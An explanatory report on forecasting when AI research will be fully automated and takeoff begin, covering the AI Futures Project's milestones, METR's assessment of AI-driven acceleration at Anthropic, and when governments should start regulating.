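# When AI research will be fully automated and takeoff begin, and when to start regulating given the uncertainty

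## What is being forecast, and what decision depends on it

AI companies use their own systems to write code, run experiments and analyse results while they build the next generation. Forecasters try to predict when AI systems will be able to do AI research without people, and when takeoff will begin. Takeoff is a period in which AI progress becomes much faster because AI systems do the research. Both dates matter to governments because rules for AI developers take time to write and enforce, and a rule that comes into force after takeoff may be too late to shape it.

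Much of the vocabulary comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong competition record. The group mostly avoids the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) because people define it so differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use, ranging from doing most economically valuable work to causing a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. A forecast of when AI will meet one definition is of little use for predicting when it will meet the others.

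### The milestones

The AI Futures Project uses a sequence of narrower milestones instead of AGI. The plain definitions below come with the tests the group wrote for its forecasting model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025).

| Milestone | In plain terms | Test in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | On 5% of the company's computing power, AIs alone code as productively as the human staff would without AI |
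| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would choose AI researchers, on their own, over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | The AI passes the AC test and, on 1% of computing power, matches the research taste of a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the best one |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not all at the same time |
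| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | The AI's lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median trained professional |

The first two rows differ in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments and ideas are worth pursuing. A company with an Automated Coder can have any experiment programmed almost immediately, but it still needs people to choose the experiments and interpret the results. With a Superhuman AI Researcher, it no longer needs people for those tasks. Such a system might still be mediocre at law or medicine, which is why TED-AI ranks higher.

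One forecaster can therefore give dates years apart without inconsistency. In December 2025 Lifland put a 30% chance on the step from Automated Coder to superintelligence taking less than a year and a 60% chance on it taking less than three, leaving 40% for longer. Two accurate headlines, one giving his date for coding and the other his date for superintelligence, could differ by a decade. Surveys of AI researchers show far wider gaps between definitions, as a later section describes.

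All four milestones concern what an AI system can do, probably first inside the company that built it. Use in ordinary workplaces comes later, and measurable effects on the economy come later still. Sarma and colleagues distinguish these stages and point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption, but the gap for AI may be shorter because software spreads faster than wiring. Regulators can tie labour policy to what happens in the labour market, but they have to tie safety rules to capability, because a dangerous system can do harm before many people use it.

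### Takeoff and the measures of progress

Takeoff depends on a feedback loop in which better AI does better research, which produces better AI. The loop can weaken because the easy improvements are found first and each new idea takes more effort to find than the last. If AI researchers improve faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, which is called an intelligence explosion. If not, progress may speed up for a while and then be limited by the supply of chips. Simulations with the AI Futures Project's model produce both results, from a takeoff of a few months to one that fizzles out.

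Forecasters use several measures to track how close takeoff is. One is **effective compute**, the computation used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company doubles its training computation and finds a method that needs half as much computation for the same result, its effective compute quadruples.

The **Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)** gives each model one score, which the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks). Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, computes its own version, the AECI. Forecasters often link the index, which summarizes test results, to effective compute, which measures what went into the model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) assume that each tenfold increase in training computation adds the same number of ECI points. Under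 that assumption, a steady rise in the index, which they put at about 15 points a year in August 2026, corresponds to effective compute growing by a constant factor each year.

A model's **time horizon** is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known series. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes. The same model's 80% horizon is shorter, so a figure is of little use without its success rate. There is a dispute about how well the tasks represent real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that tasks a computer can mark right or wrong are tidier than real work, and that usage data from inside OpenAI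 and Google show much shorter horizons for real work.

**Uplift** is how many times more productive people are with AI help than without it. Coding uplift covers only software work. Uplift is easy to confuse with the **pace of progress**, which is how fast a developer's models improve compared with an earlier period. Suppose a cook spends half an hour chopping and then waits an hour for the oven. A machine that chops ten times as fast gives her a tenfold uplift in chopping, but dinner takes 63 minutes instead of 90, which is only about 1.4 times as fast. AI research is held back in a similar way by the limited supply of computing power for experiments.

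Self-reported productivity gains can be much larger than the speedup in AI progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic staff with access to the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, while the company's AECI scores were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews and may well be too high. Even if it were exact, it would not mean that AI progress at Anthropic was 12 times faster.

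### How to read a timeline

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date of a stated milestone. Newspapers tend to reduce it to one year, and the choice of year matters a lot. To illustrate this, the figures below give a hypothetical forecaster's view, at the start of 2027, of when takeoff will begin.

| Year | Chance that takeoff begins in that year | Chance that it has begun by the end of the year | Hazard rate |
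|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 15% | 33% | 18% |
| 2029 | 11% | 44% | 16% |
| 2030 | 8% | 52% | 14% |
| 2031 | 6% | 58% | 13% |
| Later or never | 42% | | |

Our forecaster's most likely year for takeoff (the mode) is 2027, but the forecaster still thinks it 82% likely that 2027 will pass without one. The median, the date by which takeoff is as likely as not to have happened, falls in 2030.

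*AI 2027* ran into this problem. The scenario, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, described month by month how AI systems might take over AI research, and many readers took its title for a prediction of the date. That November, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published and that their medians were somewhat later. For the superhuman coder, a more demanding predecessor of the Automated Coder, Kokotajlo's median had been 2028 and Lifland's 2030. A 2027 without superhuman AI would have counted somewhat against their view but would not have refuted it.

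The mode comes before the median because these distributions have a long right tail. An event cannot happen earlier than now, but it can happen decades later than expected, or never. Lifland's forecast for the Automated Coder, made at the end of 2025 and since revised, had its 10th percentile in mid-2027, its median five years later in mid-2032, and its 90th percentile more than fifty years after that, in 2085. Kokotajlo, who expects earlier dates than Lifland, gave a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

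The last column of the table gives the hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in the next year given that it has not happened yet. This is the year's probability divided by the probability that the event has not happened by the start of that year. For 2029 that is 11 / (100 − 33), or about 16%. The same arithmetic on Lifland's percentiles, assuming an even hazard within each interval, gives about 11% a year from mid-2027 to mid-2032 and about 3% a year from then until 2085. The rate falls because, if coding still needed people in 2032, that would be evidence that current methods lack something important, and nobody knows how long a missing idea takes to find. On a forecast like this one, the hazard rate is therefore highest in the fairly near future, and a government that gets through those years without a takeoff should not assume that one is due.

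### Forecasts with a condition attached

The AI Futures Project now forecasts when AI milestones would arrive if nobody held development back, so a deliberate slowdown that delayed them would not prove the forecasts wrong. Until August 2026, the group had not settled whether it was forecasting this or what would actually happen, and some members had assumed one while the published notes implied the other. Lifland and his co-authors then decided that all their dates would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. The group's November dates carry a similar condition. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

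This condition makes the forecasts more useful for policy, since a government deciding whether to intervene wants to know what will happen if it doesn't. It also makes them harder to check, because only a year in which companies ran at full speed would provide much evidence. Suppose that the largest companies slow down together in 2027, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has urged, and that no such system appears. The forecasters could say that their condition had failed, and their critics could say that the system would not have appeared even without the slowdown.

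A forecast that assumes unhindered progress also doesn't show officials what a particular rule would do. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer questions of the form "how does the date change if we adopt this policy?", but the answers can mislead. Governments are more likely to regulate when progress already looks alarming, so among futures with strict rules, takeoff might come early on average even if the rules delayed it in every one of them. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this gap between conditional and causal questions as a known flaw of ordinary conditional forecasting.

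### The choice for governments

A government that takes these forecasts seriously but does not know which to believe has roughly three options. It can start regulating now, with a regulator, legal duties for developers and penalties. It can wait, leaving the law as it is while it gathers evidence. Or it can prepare to act, by passing powers and hiring staff now but bringing the main duties into force only on a trigger, a measurable condition fixed in advance. The trigger might be that AI systems carry out more than half of AI research, one of the signs that Sarma and colleagues would treat as a reason to revise plans built on long timelines.

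When to start regulating depends on when takeoff comes, how long rules take to work, and how much officials will learn in the meantime. The lead time is the time from the decision to regulate until the rules affect developers. The table uses invented numbers to show how the three interact. Suppose the lead time is two years. A government that decides in January 2027 has working rules in January 2029, and runs a 33% risk that takeoff has already begun. If it waits until January 2028 to decide, the risk rises to 44%. Whether the wait is worth the extra 11 percentage points of risk depends on what officials would learn in that year.

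Another year of evidence might teach officials a good deal, and a rule written too early can target the wrong thing. For instance, a legal threshold on training computation is easy to administer, but computation is only a rough measure of capability, and companies can design their models to stay just under the threshold. Waiting has what economists call option value if the extra evidence would lead to a better rule. If officials would write the same rule in 2028 as in 2027, waiting adds risk without improving the rule.

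Preparation helps by shortening the lead time. If work done during 2027 cuts it from two years to one, the government can decide in January 2028, with a year's more evidence, and still have its rules working in January 2029. The risk would be 33%, the same as if it had acted at once. This works only if the preparation actually shortens the lead time and officials use the powers when they are needed, and both are open to doubt.

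Two people who agree on all three quantities could still disagree about what to do, and no forecast can show that either is mistaken. Someone who fears losing control of AI far more than losing a few years of its benefits will accept a clumsy rule in 2027 to reduce the 44% to 33%, while someone with the opposite fears will reject it.

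## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Anyone estimating when takeoff will begin needs to know how much AI already speeds up AI research. Outsiders used to have little evidence beyond public models and company statements. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic gave METR what METR called unprecedented access to its internal data. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

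Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They thought AI probably accounted for most of the difference. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, notes that Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

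### How METR measured the pace

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a small news site, the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. They also reviewed internal data on training computation, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, lines of code and spending on AI agents. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

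The most useful data were probably the benchmark scores of models that Anthropic had not released. A company can use a new model in its own research long before customers see it, so public models lag behind its progress. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October, which The Indian Express lists under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their scores make it much harder to argue that Anthropic had made one jump, with its Mythos model, and had otherwise kept to its old rate, an argument that thezvi points out was still possible with public models alone. Adding the most recent internal model raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times, a figure Anthropic had published earlier, to about 1.9.

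In its main calculation, METR divided the rate at which the scores of Anthropic's models rose after October 2025 by the rate before it. The scores are from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If they had risen by 10 points a year before that month and by 19 points a year after it, the ratio would be 1.9. The table gives METR's result and the figures that qualify it.

| Estimate | What it describes |
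|---|---|
| 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) | Growth of Anthropic's AECI scores since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
| 1.1x to 2.9x | The same ratio under other reasonable ways of doing the analysis |
| 1.4x | The same ratio when METR included models from all developers |
| About 2x (1.3x or 3x would not surprise METR) | METR's overall judgement of Anthropic's pace in October 2026, using all its evidence |
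| Perhaps 80% | METR's guess at how much of the current speed-up is due to AI |

The 95% interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for uncertainty about how to design the analysis. When METR changed the design, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The trend is also fitted to only one year of one company's scores. METR's overall judgement therefore deserves more weight than the headline ratio, although it is harder for outsiders to check.

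The figure of 1.4 is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that the pace has doubled. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for it. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later growth look steeper than it was. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* similarly cautions that much of Anthropic's visible acceleration came from catching up with the leading developers. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own trend would presumably be the better guide to real capability. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, but the first would support an estimate of the speed-up below two.

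### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR had not expected a large acceleration, because ideas get harder to find and much of the progress so far has come from more computation. Such an acceleration would therefore require some input to research to grow unusually fast, and METR tried to work out which one had.

METR is confident that training computation did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training computation was already growing before October 2025, so only faster growth could have explained a faster pace, and METR found that it did not. Meanwhile, Anthropic's staff were using AI heavily in their research, and their answers in METR's interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. METR therefore guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called the guess substantially uncertain.

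AI capabilities can improve faster for reasons other than AI's contribution to research, such as new training methods. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew later. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four capability measures and tested how well they predicted held-out data. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models, systems that work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers introduced these models before October 2025, so they cannot simply explain what happened at Anthropic afterwards.

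Higher spending could also explain the acceleration. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* summarises an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. They leave open how much of the acceleration came from AI. Their finding is compatible with METR's result on training computation, because a company can also spend more on researchers and on chips for experiments. But it does make the 80% figure seem less certain.

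AI is contributing mainly as an assistant. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the gain came from people working with AI, and METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon do so. The speed-up METR measured therefore came before anything like a Superhuman AI Researcher existed, and probably before an Automated Coder did.

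### Why the benchmarks may mislead

AECI scores come from well-specified tasks, which a computer program or another language model can mark. Much of research is harder to judge. For example, nobody can tell whether a researcher was right to abandon a line of work after three disappointing experiments until at least a year or two later. Models may be improving twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers but have sped up much less on messier ones, and METR says this is one way it could be overstating the acceleration. METR would also be overstating the acceleration if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, since a normal rate afterward would look fast by comparison.

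There are also errors in the other direction. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again very recently, which an average over the year since October 2025 would partly hide. It also found that AECI growth had sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects. And Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming saturated, meaning that the best models already answer most questions correctly. A model may become far more capable while its score rises only from 96% to 98%.

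The measurement problem extends beyond Anthropic. METR followed its assessment on 20 November with an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A government that waits for clearer evidence may find that the evidence becomes less clear as models improve.

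### Bottlenecks over the next 12 months

Whether a doubled pace leads to takeoff depends on what might limit it. METR considered four possible limits: too few algorithmic improvements left to find, too little computation for training, too little computation for experiments, and too little data. It found no evidence that any of them would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and no sign of strongly diminishing returns. It concluded that the risk of even faster acceleration was significant.

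This is weaker than a finding that no bottleneck exists. METR said that its view of the different bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information, and that it was not confident in its latest view. Those changes happened within eleven weeks, so the view could change again. Still, the assessment doesn't support the expectation that progress will stall soon, because METR's researchers looked for an obstacle with far better access than outsiders have and did not find one. Several forecasters moved their dates earlier in response, as a later section describes.

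### The redacted evidence

Readers cannot check most of this themselves. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing items.

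Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that describing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, worsening the risks that concern METR. The commercial reason had some weight because Anthropic was preparing to go public later that month, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

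Critics reply that the public has to decide what to do about these risks and can't do so on trust. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress, and contrasts them with the detailed internal data OpenAI has published. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that he would have preferred fewer redactions but would rather have a redacted report than none. He suggests that Congress demand the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

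McCandlish's argument is stronger for the details of particular methods, which a competitor could copy, than for summary numbers. If METR had published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic's algorithms were improving, competitors would have learned that a faster rate was possible but not how to reach it. Even if the full report is not published, a government body could read it in confidence.

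Full publication would not have ended the argument, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. METR considers it less than ideal that the redactions force the public to rely on its judgement. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, so the assessment does not cover that.

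### Why individual uplift is larger than the change in pace

Anthropic's staff reported a roughly twelvefold productivity gain in October. That figure could be accurate even if the pace of progress has only doubled, because faster staff still have to wait for experiments.

Suppose people spend 50 days of a 100-day research project on coding and analysis and the other 50 waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes them four times as productive, coding and analysis take 12.5 days and the whole project takes 62.5, so it goes 1.6 times as fast. If AI makes them twelve times as productive, coding and analysis take about 4 days and the project about 54, which is 1.85 times as fast. Tripling the productivity gain therefore adds only about 15% to the pace. Even if coding and analysis took no time, the project would still take 50 days, so the pace could never more than double.

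The example assumes that the experiments stay the same however much labour a team has. In practice, a team with more labour can plan each experiment better, catch mistakes before an expensive run, or get more information out of the results, so labour can partly replace computing power. Greenblatt has proposed a rough formula that allows for this, in which the pace of research rises with the labour uplift raised to the power 0.55 and with the amount of computing power raised to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, a fourfold uplift makes research 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast, and a twelvefold uplift makes it about 3.9 times as fast.

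A true twelvefold uplift would thus make research between 1.85 and 3.9 times as fast as before, depending on how well labour can substitute for experiments. METR's judgement of about 2, with 3 as a plausible high value, fits the lower part of that range. Either the staff overestimate their uplift, or experiments hold research back more than Greenblatt's formula assumes, or both. The answer matters for takeoff because if experiments are the main constraint, even perfect AI researchers could speed up research only so far without more chips. The section on takeoff discusses this question.

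### How far to trust self-reported uplift

The self-reports have risen quickly. Anthropic's staff put their uplift at about 4x in April, when they were using Claude Mythos Preview, and at about 12x in October. According to The Indian Express, the October figure was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, which would put the Mythos 5 figure at about 6x.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, on a straightforward reading, the April figure means AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee could work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and when thinking. The author considered this very unlikely and said that believing it would radically shorten his timelines. Poll respondents may have meant something looser, such as how much faster they finish the tasks for which they use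 AI.

In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and the framing and coarseness of the questions, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. The informal polls behind the October figure have similar weaknesses.

Estimates of the speedup depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey published the same month (METR 2026), respondents said that AI tools had made them a median of 3 times as fast, but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might have an AI draw twenty extra charts in ten minutes that would have taken her two days, but she would never have spent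 two days on them, and they may be worth very little to her.

Experiments measure how long people take instead of relying on their opinions. In METR's early 2025 trial, open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. AI made the developers about 20% slower on average, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

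That trial is poor evidence about Anthropic in late 2026, because the models are much better now and some of the developers had little experience with AI tools, unlike Anthropic's staff. The tendency to overestimate one's own speedup may still carry over. But the developers overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly one and a half, and the same error would only bring October's 12x figure down to about 8x. Most of the gap between 12x and a doubled pace must have other causes, such as low-value extra work, time spent waiting for experiments, and a loose idea of what "productive" means.

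Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate uplift from code output instead of people's opinions. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI had not helped with the rest of their work. In a standard economic model, the value of their work is then the square root of the product of code and other work. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, value rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa found that this result hardly changes if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other than the model assumes.

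The estimate's main weakness is that it counts lines of code, and AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's trial, developers produced 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they were allowed AI. Dividing by 1.83 to correct for this reduces the eightfold increase in code to about 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2.1. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thought that much of the extra code might also have very low value and that the real increase could be nearer 2.5-fold, which would make the uplift only 1.6. Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5 for the uplift, but stressed that others at METR disagreed and that only Claude had checked the mathematics.

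This calculation is rough, but it is more informative than the polls because readers can check its assumptions. Under Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.5 implies that research in the spring of 2026 was going about 1.7 times as fast as it would have without AI. METR later estimated a similar figure from benchmark scores, which are a different kind of evidence.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's public statements about how much AI speeds up its research have moved closer to METR's. In April the company said that the acceleration was well short of a sustained doubling attributable to AI. In August its public report still put the factor below two. METR thought that this report understated the acceleration, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic still said in September that it saw no sustained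 doubling attributable to AI. According to thezvi, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

METR's November findings are compatible with Anthropic's September statement. METR estimated the acceleration from all causes at about 2x, while Anthropic was talking about the part due to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.7. Starting from METR's rounder figure of 2 gives 1.8. Both are slightly below Anthropic's threshold of 2. If the true pace were 3, which would not surprise METR, AI alone would have raised it to about 2.6, well above the threshold. METR's evidence is therefore not enough to say with confidence whether AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, which makes it hard to base a safety rule on "a sustained doubling", as the section on triggers discusses.

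In September Anthropic also introduced its R&D Automation Index, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. The index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. It rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, as the company acknowledged, so an error in how Claude judges such work would directly affect the result.

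The index measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, so doubling the speed would require AI to help a good deal with the other 74% too. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR about assistance being the main source of the gains. The index is also consistent with METR's finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions alone, because Claude could lead a quarter of the work without leading the most important parts. The index is most useful for showing the trend. A rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is hard to explain by rating errors alone, unless the raters became much more generous over the same period.

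McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", along with where it stands against its safety policy. There is less evidence for other companies. OpenAI and Google have published the length of real internal tasks their models can complete (see the next section), but task length does not measure how much faster either company is improving its models. METR's estimate of a doubling is for Anthropic alone. When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of only 1.4 times.

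## Dating the automation of coding by extending trends

The AI Futures Project estimates when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive by taking a quantity that rises as AI gets better at coding and extending its trend to a level that would mean full automation. Until August 2026 its model used only METR's time horizon for this. That month the project added coding uplift and the leading AI company's revenue, because it had come to think the horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead each choose their own inputs and weights, and the group gives uplift the most weight.

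| Method | Input | Curve | Level taken to mean AC | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Length of coding task that models complete, from METR | Exponential or steeper as effective compute grows | An 80% horizon of one year (Kokotajlo, April 2026) | Some finite task length corresponds to AC |
| Coding uplift | Uplift minus 1, from surveys and judgement | Roughly exponential | 20x in the simple version, 32x in the full model | Large speed-ups of human engineers lead to AI that can work without them |
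| Revenue | Annualised revenue of the leading AI developer | Exponential as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises | A revenue that each forecaster guesses | Revenue keeps tracking capability, and the guess is about right |

### Time horizon

METR calculates a model's horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to the model's success rates on software tasks that people with relevant expertise have also done. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the 50% horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The figures below come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), except the last, which *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes from the news site The Information.

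| Model | Release | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little more than threefold a year. In January 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its estimate of the growth rate became much higher. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of that update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for correct results) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. According to Faisal, the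 doubling time was still about 3.6 months in November 2026.

Individual points in the series are much less certain than the trend. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks and few were left for it to fail. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". If a forecast started from that model alone and assumed a doubling every four months, the two ends of the interval would give dates 15 months apart.

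METR extended its tests to longer tasks on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new set. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. Models did worse where success was a matter of judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Weak judgement is a bigger obstacle to a Superhuman AI Researcher than to an Automated Coder, but software engineers also have to decide what to build and whether code is good enough to keep.

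#### From a horizon to a date

To get a date from the series, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon AC requires. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from an 80% horizon of three years to one of one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

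Kokotajlo's figures give a rough date. The technology writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that Claude Mythos Preview had the best 80% horizon on METR's chart in early 2026, at about four hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, 500 times as long, so reaching it takes about nine doublings. At four months per doubling, the horizon would get there in spring 2029, three years after the model's release in April 2026. Requiring three years of work instead of one would delay the date only to autumn 2029.

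The shape of the curve can matter more. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, nine doublings take about 24 months instead of 36, which gives spring 2028. If each takes 20% less, the date is autumn 2027. Under both assumptions, the horizon becomes infinite at a definite date, because doubling times that shrink by a constant percentage add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many doublings. With a 10% reduction, that total is 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite in August 2029.

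*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes the group's December 2025 forecast, argues that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. Such a system would have no finite time horizon, so the trend line must eventually steepen sharply. The argument is persuasive, but it does not show that the line will steepen before AC arrives. Automation of AI research could also bend the line upwards, while limits on chips, energy and investment could bend it downwards.

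The faster-than-exponential curve has had one partial test. In a LessWrong thread, tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a commenter pointed out that the curve in *AI 2027* reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was only 25 minutes that August. The commenter doubted that any model would be eight times better within the year, and none was. But Mythos Preview reached about four hours only a few months later than the curve predicted. *AI 2027* therefore did better than its critics expected, though an ordinary exponential with a short doubling time could also fit this result.

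#### Whether any horizon means AC

The AI Futures Project itself doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to AC, and METR's tasks support that doubt. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. A computer can score all of the tasks, none involves other agents, and few require careful use of limited resources or carry a heavy penalty for a mistake. An engineer on a real project may find in the third week that another team has changed the system her code depends on. A model that can complete a year-long task with fixed instructions might still cope badly with that change.

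Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. If those people were slower than specialists would have been, METR's task lengths and time horizons are overestimates. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that a 50% success rate is a low standard and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. The forecasters partly answer this by using the 80% horizon. A company can also run a model several times and keep the attempt that passes its tests, but only where it has tests that catch the failures.

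### Coding uplift

With uplift, it is easier to say what level would mean AC. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extend the trend in the gain (uplift minus 1). Kokotajlo's median inputs in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2x, a gain that doubles every 5 months, and AC at an uplift of 20x.

The gain has to rise from 2 − 1 = 1 to 20 − 1 = 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months per doubling, that takes 21 months, so AC arrives in about May 2028. Uplift would be 3x in January 2027, 5x in June, 9x in November and 17x in April 2028. In the full model, AI also speeds up progress in AI and the gain starts to double faster as AC approaches, but the results are similar.

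The table changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time.

| Change | Doublings needed | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | Late 2027 |
| Present uplift is 4x | 2.7 | Autumn 2027 |
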